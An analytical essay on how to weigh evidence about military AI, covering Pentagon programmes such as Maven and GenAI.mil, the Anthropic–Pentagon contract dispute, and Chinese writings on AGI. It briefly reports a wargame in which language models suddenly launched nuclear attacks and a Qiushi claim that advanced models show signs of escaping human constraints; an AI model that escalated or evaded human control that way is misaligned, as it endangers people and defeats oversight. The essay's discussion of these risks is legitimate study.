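Hegseth gave the seven projects six months, until 9 July, to hold a first demonstration with real users. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. The lack of a statement is easier to verify than the missed deadline, because the Pentagon could have held a demonstration for officials in private. GenAI.mil, at least, already had users in December 2025, before Hegseth signed the memorandum.

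It is also the project with the most visible progress. On 31 August, nearly eight months after Hegseth asked for new models within 30 days, the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT and Grok had joined Google's Gemini on the portal (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference in September that going from inviting proposals to getting permission to run software on military networks could take 18 months (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). Updating an approved model to its next version is presumably quicker.

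The Pentagon's figures for AI use are hard to interpret. In June it reported a 1,775 per cent increase. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, pointed out that fewer than half of the Pentagon's employees were using the technology and that nobody had shown whether the work done with it was any good. The increase may also have started from a very small base.

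In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), anonymous officials disagreed about how useful the portal was. One refused to look at work that staff had not put through AI at least once. Another said that a paid chatbot at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect GenAI.mil to an inbox. In July, however, the GenAI.mil task force was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents. Both accounts may be right, since what people can do probably varies with their network and command. *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) also reported in November that some early results in the services had fallen short of the hype.

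Agent Network is harder to track. In June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) described software that sounds much like what Hegseth asked for. But several Pentagon offices are working on agents, so the software may be another office's project rather than Agent Network.

### Professional journals and their disclaimers

Hegseth's memorandum is authoritative, but the professional journals in which American officers and defence scholars argue about AI are not. The National Defense University publishes *Joint Force Quarterly*, the Army publishes *Military Review*, and the Army War College publishes *Parameters*. Air University, the Air Force's centre for professional education, has its own journals. The U.S. Naval Institute, a private association, publishes *Proceedings*, the best-known naval journal.

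Articles in these journals normally carry a disclaimer like Erickson's, stating that the views are the author's own. This lets a serving officer call a programme a mistake without committing the Navy to that view. It also makes it an error for a foreign analyst to quote a major's article as evidence of American doctrine. Serving authors generally have to submit their drafts for security review, so the absence of a system from published articles is very weak evidence that it does not exist.

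Trust and adoption are prominent subjects outside the official journals. Kane and Chaudhry, writing for the defence site War on the Rocks, agree with Hegseth that the Pentagon had too many rules and needed to remove some. But they think a military gains more advantage from using a technology widely than from having the most advanced system first. Wide use requires trained people, legal staff and testers. In May the Pentagon went from one approved AI supplier on its most secret networks to eight, but they write that it did not expand testing to match.

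On trust, Kane and Chaudhry argue that older military AI did one task and stayed fixed, so the results of one round of tests could stay valid for years. Language models do many tasks, and suppliers keep replacing them. If nobody has worked out where a new model fails, some users will defer to it because it writes fluently and supplies exact coordinates, and others will stop using it after a bad experience. Chinese writers worry about the same two reactions. Kane and Chaudhry support their argument with a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those models are several generations old, so the range is a poor guide to current ones. The argument doesn't depend on it, though, because a military still has to find out where each new model fails.

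They also criticise a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, which made reliability and control one of its four pillars but named no office to look after them and provided no money.

Stanley has a more optimistic view of command. He told a conference in May that people and machines both make mistakes, and that a good team of the two can catch more of them. In his account, software processes the data quickly while a person supplies context, judgement and legal intent. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software does the collecting, people could have more time to think. But commanders may prefer to use that time for more strikes, in which case each decision would get no more attention than before.

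### Audits, budgets and tests

American readers can also use records that officials produce because somebody outside the military can demand them. China publishes very little of this kind.

In documents called *budget justifications*, the Pentagon explains to Congress what it wants to buy. For the 2027 fiscal year it requested $2.3 billion for two command systems, the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen at CSIS, a Washington research centre. A request that large is good evidence that the Pentagon is serious about a system, but it is not evidence that the system works. Congress may also change the amount.

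In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and commanders of every service and of close allies. According to CSIS's summary of the audit, the Pentagon had no framework to guide the plan and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals. The services were duplicating one another's work, data rules hindered the effort, and people knew little about what others had learned from experiments. Some of this resembles the Chinese complaint about "scattered and chaotic conditions". The American account is more reliable because an auditor can ask for internal papers and has no professional stake in data links.

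The director of the Pentagon's operational test office reports to Congress each year on how major weapons and systems performed in realistic trials. These reports are the closest thing in the public record to an independent judgement of performance, though some details are secret. The office can only report on tests that take place, so readers may learn less if the Barrier Removal Board waives many tests.

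Congressional hearings and legislation also force the Pentagon to explain its plans. Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command with powers like those of a military service, and officials have to consult Congress about those powers. The two officials setting up the command have written that, if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate authority he already has.

### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. The plan was meant to offset China's advantage in numbers. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported for the Associated Press that the programme faced immense problems with technology and staffing.

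Press reports around the deadline put Replicator's deliveries in the hundreds. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a full count, and it kept some of the chosen models secret. The public can therefore tell that Replicator fell well short of its target, but not by exactly how much, or how many of the delivered drones could operate together without a pilot for each. Outsiders usually learn even less about a military programme. They can tell that this one fell short because Hicks publicly gave a rough number and a date.

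Her successors have been more careful. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, to bring the military's scattered drone projects under one four-star headquarters. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports on a one-page memo she obtained, dated 30 November, that requires a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and initial operations by 1 October 2027. The command could meet both deadlines without any more drones reaching units. In the mission statement Vincent quotes, it promises "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" but gives no quantity.

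### Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to find objects in drone video, because the military was recording more than its analysts could watch. Google worked on it and left in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir, a data company, took over as the main contractor. The project's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources on one map. In 2024 the command responsible for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources.

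Public demonstrations show how the system is used to order a strike. Image-recognition software finds a possible target in satellite or drone imagery and draws a yellow box round it. After people check the label, a user selects the target, and the system lists the weapons that could hit it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. This is close to the "order dispatch" that Gao and Chen described, except that the user's choice is easy to see.

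Maven is clearly fielded. All the combatant commands use it, and Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. It reportedly had 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS's more recent estimate of 80,000 extrapolates from Palantir's statement that the number doubles every six months. The estimate may well be right, but it relies on a growth rate from the company that sells the software.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the output of a famously efficient cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. Exercises are easier than wars, though, and the comparison covers only speed and staff numbers, not whether the smaller team chose its targets as well.

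Stanley said that American forces used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran. A spokesperson cited in Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* said that classified use rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next, and that use of language models peaked at about 20 billion tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) in a day. Token counts measure how much the models were used, not whether their output was useful. When the reporter asked what this use had produced, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples.

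Accounts of the first day differ on what Maven helped the military do. CSIS writes that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before Maven. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the military used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets, at more than twice the tempo of the opening of the 2003 invasion. Generating targets is different from striking them, and the two multiples also have different baselines.

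A person familiar with Claude's military uses told CBS News that it was mainly used to sift and summarise intelligence reports, and that people still directed the choice of targets. This account is compatible with Claude helping to rank targets, but it suggests a smaller role than Kane and Chaudhry describe.

The public figures are of little use for judging accuracy. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air defence sites and 1,450 industrial sites, which together make up less than two-fifths of the total. Reporters found destroyed civilian buildings, and critics blamed excessive reliance on AI. On the first day, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school next to a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date. If so, faster software would not have prevented the strike and might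 have made it more likely, since a system can process an outdated database entry as quickly as a current one. Nobody outside the military knows whether Maven contributed to that strike. Judging the system would require knowing how many targets it found first, how often its labels were wrong, and how many of its suggestions people rejected.

### What the Anthropic dispute made public

Technology companies rarely publish the terms on which they sell to the military. Anthropic's terms became public because the company sued the Pentagon. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out many facts that neither side disputed.

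American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version called Claude Gov. By January 2026 the terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two prohibitions, which existed only in the contract. It could not see what the military typed into Claude, and it could not change a model or shut it down once the model was running on the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new version themselves. Compliance therefore depended on the Pentagon keeping its word, and an outsider could not have learned from the contract how the military used the model.

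In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI would make possible in surveillance. Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over military decisions.

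At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which bars a company from certain contracts, or perhaps use a wartime production law to compel it to supply Claude. Together, the threats implied that the company was both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

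Michael had explained his reasons in a four-page memo. He feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and wrote that the company had demanded an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later said this referred to a December meeting where, by his account, Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call for permission to make an exception to either limit. He also cited an executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

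Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the two courts that reviewed the designations disagreed. In California on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under the narrower law. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that the Pentagon no longer relied on its claim that the company had access to deployed models. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation two to one, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

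The appeals judges disagreed mainly about the word "manipulate". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a company can manipulate a product without a bad motive. Anthropic may be unable to change a deployed model, but its training shapes how each new version behaves, and the Pentagon has to keep updating. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant sabotage and deception, and that a supplier who openly enforces its terms does neither. She warned that, on the majority's reading, the next supplier would also have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

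On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November, and the designation remains in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree because it has overturned decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but that is a small number of cases to generalise from.

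Michael said in September that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified work had already moved to other companies' models, and that Maven had switched months earlier. He also said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better". Because Michael wrote the memo against Anthropic, that claim would be more credible if it came from the users themselves.

### What stays classified

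Hegseth's memorandum has a classified annex, which he sent separately, and he refers to other annexes with their own "special initiatives". The seven public projects are therefore only part of the programme, and outsiders can't tell how large a part. The secret initiatives may include the most advanced work, or ordinary work whose disclosure would reveal something about intelligence sources.

Some information that used to be public has also disappeared. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office. Its new website names only two officials. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was now in charge of the Maven Smart System.

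The Pentagon acknowledges that it handles secrets badly. In October it launched a trial of AI for managing sensitive information. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that an internal memo blamed "dysfunction" on outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying documents. The program could clear old files for release or mark new ones secret much faster than people do now, so whether the public sees more will depend on the rules officials give the software.

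## How does an analyst decide how much weight a military text deserves?

A quotation from a Chinese officer may be only an opinion, even if it reads like a statement of policy. Two colonels wrote *Unrestricted Warfare*, a well-known book on the future of war, as individuals. *The Science of Military Strategy* was written by 35 researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, who coordinated it with the relevant PLA departments. Peter Mattis, who studies the PLA, suggests in *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* (War on the Rocks, 2015) that readers should distrust any analyst who prefers the colonels' book.

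The second book is authoritative, meaning that it states an institution's position and not just the author's opinion. Authoritative texts can still be vague, out of date or wrong, but an analyst who wants to find out what the PLA has decided needs to know whether a text is authoritative.

### Six tests

An analyst first checks who published the text. Analysts at CNA, an American research organisation formerly called the Center for Naval Analyses, developed the best-known guidelines for this. Erickson (2013) explains in *Chinese Anti-Ship Ballistic Missile (ASBM) Development* that a highly authoritative book comes from the PLA's own press and deals with a subject within its remit. People from across the PLA contribute to the book and review it, and the whole force receives it as high-level teaching material. Mattis (2015) adds in *Observations on PLA Studies* that such a book usually has chief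 editors and an editorial committee instead of individually named authors.

*The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns* (2004), a 406-page handbook for what was then the PLA's missile force, fits this description well. Its chief editor was the force's deputy commander, but the cover and spine carry only the force's name. In the foreword, the headquarters of the General Staff states that the book is for "all military forces, colleges, and universities". Erickson therefore treats its short discussion of firing ballistic missiles at aircraft carriers as the institution's view. Western scholars largely overlooked that discussion for several years.

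The analyst next checks who wrote the text and what post they hold. Erickson found that authors in magazines from China's state shipbuilding industry rarely gave an affiliation. Many seemed to be using pen names, because the characters for "sea" and "military" appeared in their names suspiciously often. Knowing an officer's rank isn't enough either. Mattis points out that many officers who speak in public work in propaganda rather than in fighting units, and that newspapers sometimes list an officer in a post long after someone else has taken it over.

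The intended readers matter because a text written for PLA officers has to be of some use to them. China's defence white papers are written partly for foreigners, and Mattis calls them propaganda. Because propaganda has to contain some truth to work, he still recommends them for basic terms and policies, but not for the PLA's capabilities or the number of its units.

The fourth thing an analyst considers is the text's genre. Erickson divides Chinese writing on the anti-ship missile into doctrinal books, which explain to officers how the PLA means to fight; technical papers, which model one narrow problem; and general articles, which introduce a subject to a wide audience, sometimes in an overexcited tone. He found technical mistakes in the general articles and great disagreement among them, even on fundamental points.

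An analyst should then look for the same claim in other authoritative texts. In 2002 Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, said that the country had a "period of strategic opportunity", about 20 years of international calm in which to pursue reform at home. Xi repeated the judgement in 2017, so it was clearly the party's position. Copies of one article on several websites do not count as separate texts. Repetition also doesn't make a vague phrase clear. In the early 1990s Deng Xiaoping told officials to "hide our capabilities and bide our time" but also to "do something", and people have quoted him ever since without agreeing on what he meant.

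Finally, an analyst needs an accurate translation. Software can now turn a Chinese journal into readable English in seconds, but Morris (2026) argues in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* that people still have to judge how much an author or institution matters, tell doctrine from speculation, and translate key military terms consistently. A fluent translation may even make errors harder to notice, because readers can't see which word choices were uncertain.

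### Three kinds of Chinese text

The tests give very different results for the texts that analysts of Chinese military AI quote most.

| Text | Who is behind it | What it is best evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| *The Science of Military Strategy* | A military academy or university, as an institution | What senior officers learn about strategy |
| A *PLA Daily* theory column | Named authors and the newspaper's editors | Ideas that officers may discuss in front of the whole force |
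| A technical paper | Named engineers and their institute | Problems that the institute is working on |

*The Science of Military Strategy* deserves the most weight because officers study it, commanders use it as a reference, and its authors write for an institution. The Academy of Military Sciences and the PLA's National Defense University have produced six editions over four decades. Morris considers the academy's 2013 edition the most authoritative because of its detail and its authors, but it predates both the PLA's reorganisation and modern language models. He thinks the university's 2020 edition mostly repeats earlier ones, with new sections on technology and China's security. PLA participants at an unofficial dialogue suggested to Morris that neither institution was preparing another edition.

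The 2020 edition of the textbook is good evidence that the university wants officers to think about AI, but an analyst who quotes it as a settled plan gives it more weight than it deserves. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, reads it as a "decisive doctrinal turn" and a "roadmap" for the PLA. But a roadmap would need steps, dates and somebody responsible for them, which a strategy textbook is unlikely to contain. Bassler and Noon also found, after this edition came out, that the PLA had not defined "intelligentization".

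A *PLA Daily* theory column deserves much less weight than the textbook. The editors check that it fits the party's line, so its publication shows that the subject is acceptable, but they don't adopt every argument in it. Takagi read both sceptics and enthusiasts in the newspaper, and they could not all have been stating policy.

A technical paper carries almost no authority on what the PLA intends. For example, researchers at the missile force's engineering college modelled a warhead that steers towards a carrier's predicted position and keeps updating the prediction. Under ideal conditions, they calculated, half of the warheads would land within about 12 metres of the aim point. They were describing a simulation and gave no figures for any real Chinese missile. Even so, Erickson ranks technical papers above general articles, which makes sense for his question. He wanted to know whether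 China was seriously developing the missile, and specialists at known institutes are better evidence of that than magazine writers. Someone asking about policy would probably learn more from the newspaper. (Whether a credible text tells us anything about a working weapon is a further question.)

### The AGI article in *PLA Daily*

On 21 January 2025, *PLA Daily* published a full-page article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. An annotated English translation, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2026. Before then, the article had received little attention in the West beyond a brief newsletter mention and a partial translation with errors.

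The article deserves some weight because it appeared in the PLA's own newspaper. But it ran on page 7, in the Military Forum section, as part of a column called "Perspectives on Intelligentized Warfare", which had appeared more than 70 times by April 2023. Xinhua and other outlets also carried the article, but only as copies.

The strongest reason to give the paper weight is its authors' standing. Both work at the College of Joint Operations of the PLA's National Defense University. Hu held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Xi personally signed the order for one of Hu's military honours. By 2020, Hu's audio course on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on the PLA's education platform. The translator concludes that an article on AGI by Hu "is not futurism", which goes a bit too far. Hu's career shows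 that the PLA respects his knowledge of simulation and war, but he could still be speculating about AGI.

The readers are mainly serving soldiers and armed police, and the article is plainly a discussion piece. Most of its headings are questions, such as "Will AGI be the ultimate deterrent?" An editor introduces the article as exploring these questions "together with the reader", and a second editor's note recommends an open mind.

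Rong and Hu expect AGI to speed up science, not just improve existing weapons, and think the PLA should treat AGI as a priority. They accept that better intelligence could prevent some wars that would otherwise begin through miscalculation. But AGI could make leaders overconfident, and if it favours the attacker, the best defence may be to strike first.

Rong and Hu start their discussion of deterrence from nuclear weapons, which deter because they are too destructive to use. AGI fits this model badly, since nobody has experience with it and each side could easily overestimate the other. They also raise, but don't resolve, a dilemma over who has the authority to fire. If people keep it, AGI deters much less, presumably because it loses its speed, but if AGI has it, machines decide who lives and dies.

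They also doubt that people could control AGI. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who said he had never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one. They conclude that AI must stay under human control and be "aligned" with human values, and that the PLA must guard against an enemy's surprise attack with AGI. Their reasoning is loose in places. For example, the translator notes that they argue people should control AI because people might misuse it in a moment of passion.

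Rong and Hu mistakenly credit Cornell University with a wargame in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks. Researchers at Stanford, Georgia Tech and elsewhere ran that study, and Cornell only hosts the website where they posted it. Press reports often made the same mistake, so Rong and Hu probably relied on the press here and not on inside knowledge.

A lack of repetition counts against the article. The translator found no follow-up to its idea of AGI as an uncontrollable strategic technology, and later PLA writing turned to practical matters such as procurement and using the Chinese language model DeepSeek. Perhaps nobody took up the ideas, or the discussion continued where foreigners can't see it.

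Translation is the hardest part of assessing this article, because the Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or simply "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that can do many office tasks. Sometimes the context helps. In a January 2026 dialogue in *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, a commentator contrasted the enthusiasm for 通用人工智能 with how people talk about superintelligence, so the term probably means AGI there. Rong and Hu's article is clearer because they use the English letters "AGI" through most of it, and the editor defines AGI as being on a par with human intelligence.

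The translator takes the English letters "AGI" as a sign that Rong and Hu mean a transformative technology. But they first treat large language models as a sign of an AGI still to come, and later write that "large language models are a representative form of AGI". Some of their claims may therefore be about software that already existed in 2025. If they used the term in two senses, choosing the right English word doesn't remove the ambiguity.

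### Is Beijing pursuing AGI?

The term's ambiguity matters because analysts disagree about whether the Chinese government is trying to build AGI, a dispute the translator summarises. Matthew Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025, argued that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, had argued four months earlier that there was little evidence of an AGI effort directed from the top, and that talk of a race served Western companies. Kyle Chan of RAND reached a similar view in February 2026, finding that policy documents rarely mentioned AGI and that the term did not come up at Xi's Politburo study session in April 2025.

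Johnson relied heavily on policy documents containing the term 通用人工智能. The translator thinks most of them make better sense if the term means general-purpose AI, and other evidence supports this reading. The government's "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims for 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, which are targets for spreading AI through the economy rather than for building the most capable system.

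Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. The founder of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI." *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that another company, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". But a company can pursue AGI even if its government hasn't decided to, as several American companies did.

The article by Rong and Hu matters because Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector. It shows that two scholars at the PLA's top university were taking AGI seriously in early 2025, and that editors thought the whole force should read about it. It contains no budget, programme or order, so it provides hardly any evidence that Beijing was pursuing AGI. The translator sensibly warns against assuming that nobody in China's "uppermost echelons" thinks strategically about AGI, but an article by two scholars can't show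 what the high command thinks.

Mayer writes that the PLA treats AGI as an extension of intelligentization and "not as an ethical dilemma", citing a single Chinese journal article. In another article, Rong and Hu discuss at length whether machines should make life-and-death decisions. Neither article represents the PLA as a whole, but Rong and Hu's is enough to show that Mayer's generalisation is too broad.

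### The *Qiushi* essay

In November 2026 a much more prominent Chinese publication, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, published a warning about AI. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also writes that AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

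The essay deserves more weight as evidence of the party's view of AI than anything on page 7 of *PLA Daily*. Its author's standing is harder to judge, because the byline "Qing Yuan" gives no post and may be a pen name. Michael Swaine, an American scholar of China, calls texts that fall between official statements and personal opinions "quasi-authoritative". He includes *People's Daily* commentaries signed with pen names that are puns. If Qing Yuan is a pen name of this kind, the essay is probably quasi-authoritative too.

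The essay's main readers are party officials, most of them civilians. It went online three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, so it may also have been meant for foreign governments. Qing Yuan devotes one sentence to the threat to human survival and far more space to export controls, exclusive clubs of rich countries and the shortage of computing power in poor ones. The essay recommends that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and does not propose slowing AI down.

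Eleven days later, *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage on survival word for word. This shows that the editors were comfortable with it, but not that anyone else in the party had adopted it. The essay quotes Xi's July speech calling for safe and controllable AI, but the quoted passages don't mention human survival. It is also unclear whether Qing Yuan's term 智能爆发 means an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, or a looser "burst" of intelligence.

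Qing Yuan also warns that automated command systems leave less time for decisions, and that a mistake by an algorithm could quickly escalate a conflict. But the essay names no weapon, unit or PLA plan. Rong and Hu's article has lower standing but is a better source on how officers think about AGI.

### The same tests on an American article

Joel Wuthnow, a scholar at the American National Defense University, wrote the article on open sources in The Asan Forum, a journal from a South Korean research institute. The foreign publisher, the genre (an essay on method) and the usual disclaimer at the end all indicate that the article is not a statement of Pentagon policy. Wuthnow treats China's long-term aims as an open question, whereas the Pentagon's official strategy at the time stated flatly that China sought to displace the United States and achieve "global preeminence". A Chinese analyst who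 quoted the article as the Pentagon's view would have badly misjudged how certain the Pentagon was.

Erickson cautiously suggests that the closest American equivalents of the PLA journal *China Military Science* are *Joint Force Quarterly* and *Parameters*. Chinese readers could reasonably give an article in *Parameters* about as much weight as Americans give one in *China Military Science*, treating it as informed and worth reading but not binding. Chinese readers also face translation problems. For example, a reader of Hegseth's AI strategy has to know that "alignment" is a term from AI research and does not refer to alliances.

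Chinese analysts also depend less on such articles. Wuthnow thinks they can work out American intentions much more precisely than Americans can work out China's, because the United States publishes its budgets and debates strategy in public.

### What a state says, builds and does

Wuthnow's own method is to compare what a state says with what it builds and does. In 2015 Xi pledged not to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but satellite photographs soon showed China militarising them. An analyst could not have learned this by studying Xi's authority, because he was already China's top leader. By contrast, Beijing often hinted at using force against Taiwan, but when Wuthnow was writing, its shipyards did not seem to be preparing for a major landing.

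The comparison is harder for software, as Stokes pointed out. Wuthnow gives five conditions for using open sources well, and all of them apply to the question of whether Beijing is pursuing AGI:

1. *The sources have to stay available.* The link to the full *PLA Daily* issue with Rong and Hu's article no longer works.
2. *Analysts have to separate signal from noise.* Wuthnow warns that a provocative remark by an officer on a television debate doesn't mean escalation is coming. He would still note the remark and look for confirmation elsewhere.
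3. *They have to consider other explanations*, such as the services' rivalry over budgets. *PLA Daily* may have run an article on AGI because it had a regular column to fill and a famous author.
4. *They have to understand how decisions are made.* Hu's article would matter much more if outsiders knew that his ideas reached the people who plan the PLA's spending.
5. *They have to be open to evidence against their view.* Dangerous encounters between Chinese and American ships and aircraft make headlines, but most encounters are safe and professional. On AGI, people who believe that Beijing is racing need to explain why the "AI+" plan is about adoption. People who think it has no interest need to explain why its military newspaper gave the subject a full page.

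## How well do publications track what a military can actually do?

An analyst can identify a book as the PLA's official view and still not know whether any unit has the weapons it describes. Turning a published idea into a system that soldiers can use normally takes years, and many ideas never get that far.

### From algorithm to use

Suppose researchers at a Chinese military university publish a method for dividing targets among 50 drones. The method would normally have to go through seven stages: algorithm, simulation, prototype, field test, purchase, training and use by a brigade in a war.

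The *algorithm* is the easiest step for outsiders to observe, because researchers publish it. They might prove that their method always divides the targets well among a group of drones, provided that every drone knows where the others are. The proof can be correct even if real drones would often lose contact. Readers also can't tell from the paper whether anyone in the armed forces wanted the method.

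In a simulation, researchers decide how the enemy behaves and how often the radio links fail. The missile engineers who calculated an accuracy of about 12 metres, for example, assumed ideal conditions. Researchers also tend to publish the settings in which a new method beats older ones, so readers may never learn how it performs in others.

To build a *prototype*, engineers have to make the method work on real drones, which have small computers, limited batteries and imperfect sensors. NUDT's televised swarm tests had reached this step by January 2026. But a television report can leave out how many attempts the team needed, how many drones dropped out and whether an engineer had to step in.

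*Field tests* put the system in more realistic conditions, but outsiders seldom hear about the ones that fail. Hively (2026), in *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm*, reported that a Chinese team had set a world record with 116 underwater drones. This is an achievement because radio hardly works under water, but nobody was trying to jam or sink the drones. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, summarised an article by a research institute of CETC, a state-owned electronics company. The institute warned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat, and recommended asking instead whether a swarm can survive, understand its surroundings and plan.

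A working system may still fail at *purchase*, because it costs too much or a rival project has more influential supporters. A military may also buy a system before it works, as the US Army nearly did in 2009. Purchases leave some public records, but a military can keep the important ones secret.

Training determines whether a system spreads through the force or stays with a few enthusiasts. The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (2026) described PLA brigades experimenting with their own defences against drones, and analysts warned that the brigades were duplicating one another's efforts. A news story about one brigade may therefore describe a local experiment that no other brigade has copied.

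Use in war also depends on whether commanders let people act on a system's output. According to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026), writers in *PLA Daily* cited Delta, the Ukrainian military's shared battlefield map, and argued that drone warfare was too fast for China's chain of command. American analysts doubted that the party would let officers decide for themselves. If a brigade has to ask permission before each strike, software that assigns targets in seconds may save very little time.

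Chinese officers can learn only so much from studying other people's wars. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026) described China's study of the war as the most systematic of any outside power, but limited because China is not fighting. *What’s so Intelligent About China’s Warfare?*, from India's Takshashila Institution, adds that PLA authors often treat AI as a shortcut that makes up for missing combat experience. That hope could hide problems in training and in cooperation between the services that better software would not fix.

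### What distorts the published record

The number of papers on a subject depends partly on how easy they are to write and how much people need to publish. Students need papers to graduate, and academics need them for promotion. Anyone with a computer can simulate a drone swarm, but building one takes money, aircraft and permission to fly. There will therefore be many more papers about swarms than working swarms, even if the PLA is making good progress.

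The best evidence on authors' incentives comes from older Chinese writing on using ballistic missiles against ships, which Erickson and Yang surveyed in *Using the Land to Control the Sea?* (2009). The Second Artillery, as the PLA's missile force was then called, produced many of the technical papers, and none of them was pessimistic. Most analysts connected with the navy and the state shipbuilding industry thought the missile would be technically difficult or dangerous to use. The Second Artillery stood to control the new weapon, whereas the navy wanted aircraft carriers and had little reason to say how easily a missile might sink one. Few authors took a position that suited neither side, such as that the missile was feasible but a bad idea. A count of optimistic papers would therefore have partly measured how much the missile force published.

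Bresnick noted that some authors have no access to secret work, and Erickson and Yang thought that some writers on the missile probably did not know what China could do. An academic without that access might work on a problem that a military laboratory solved long ago, which could lead readers to underestimate the PLA. Readers could also overestimate the PLA if an academic designs software for a sensor that nobody has built.

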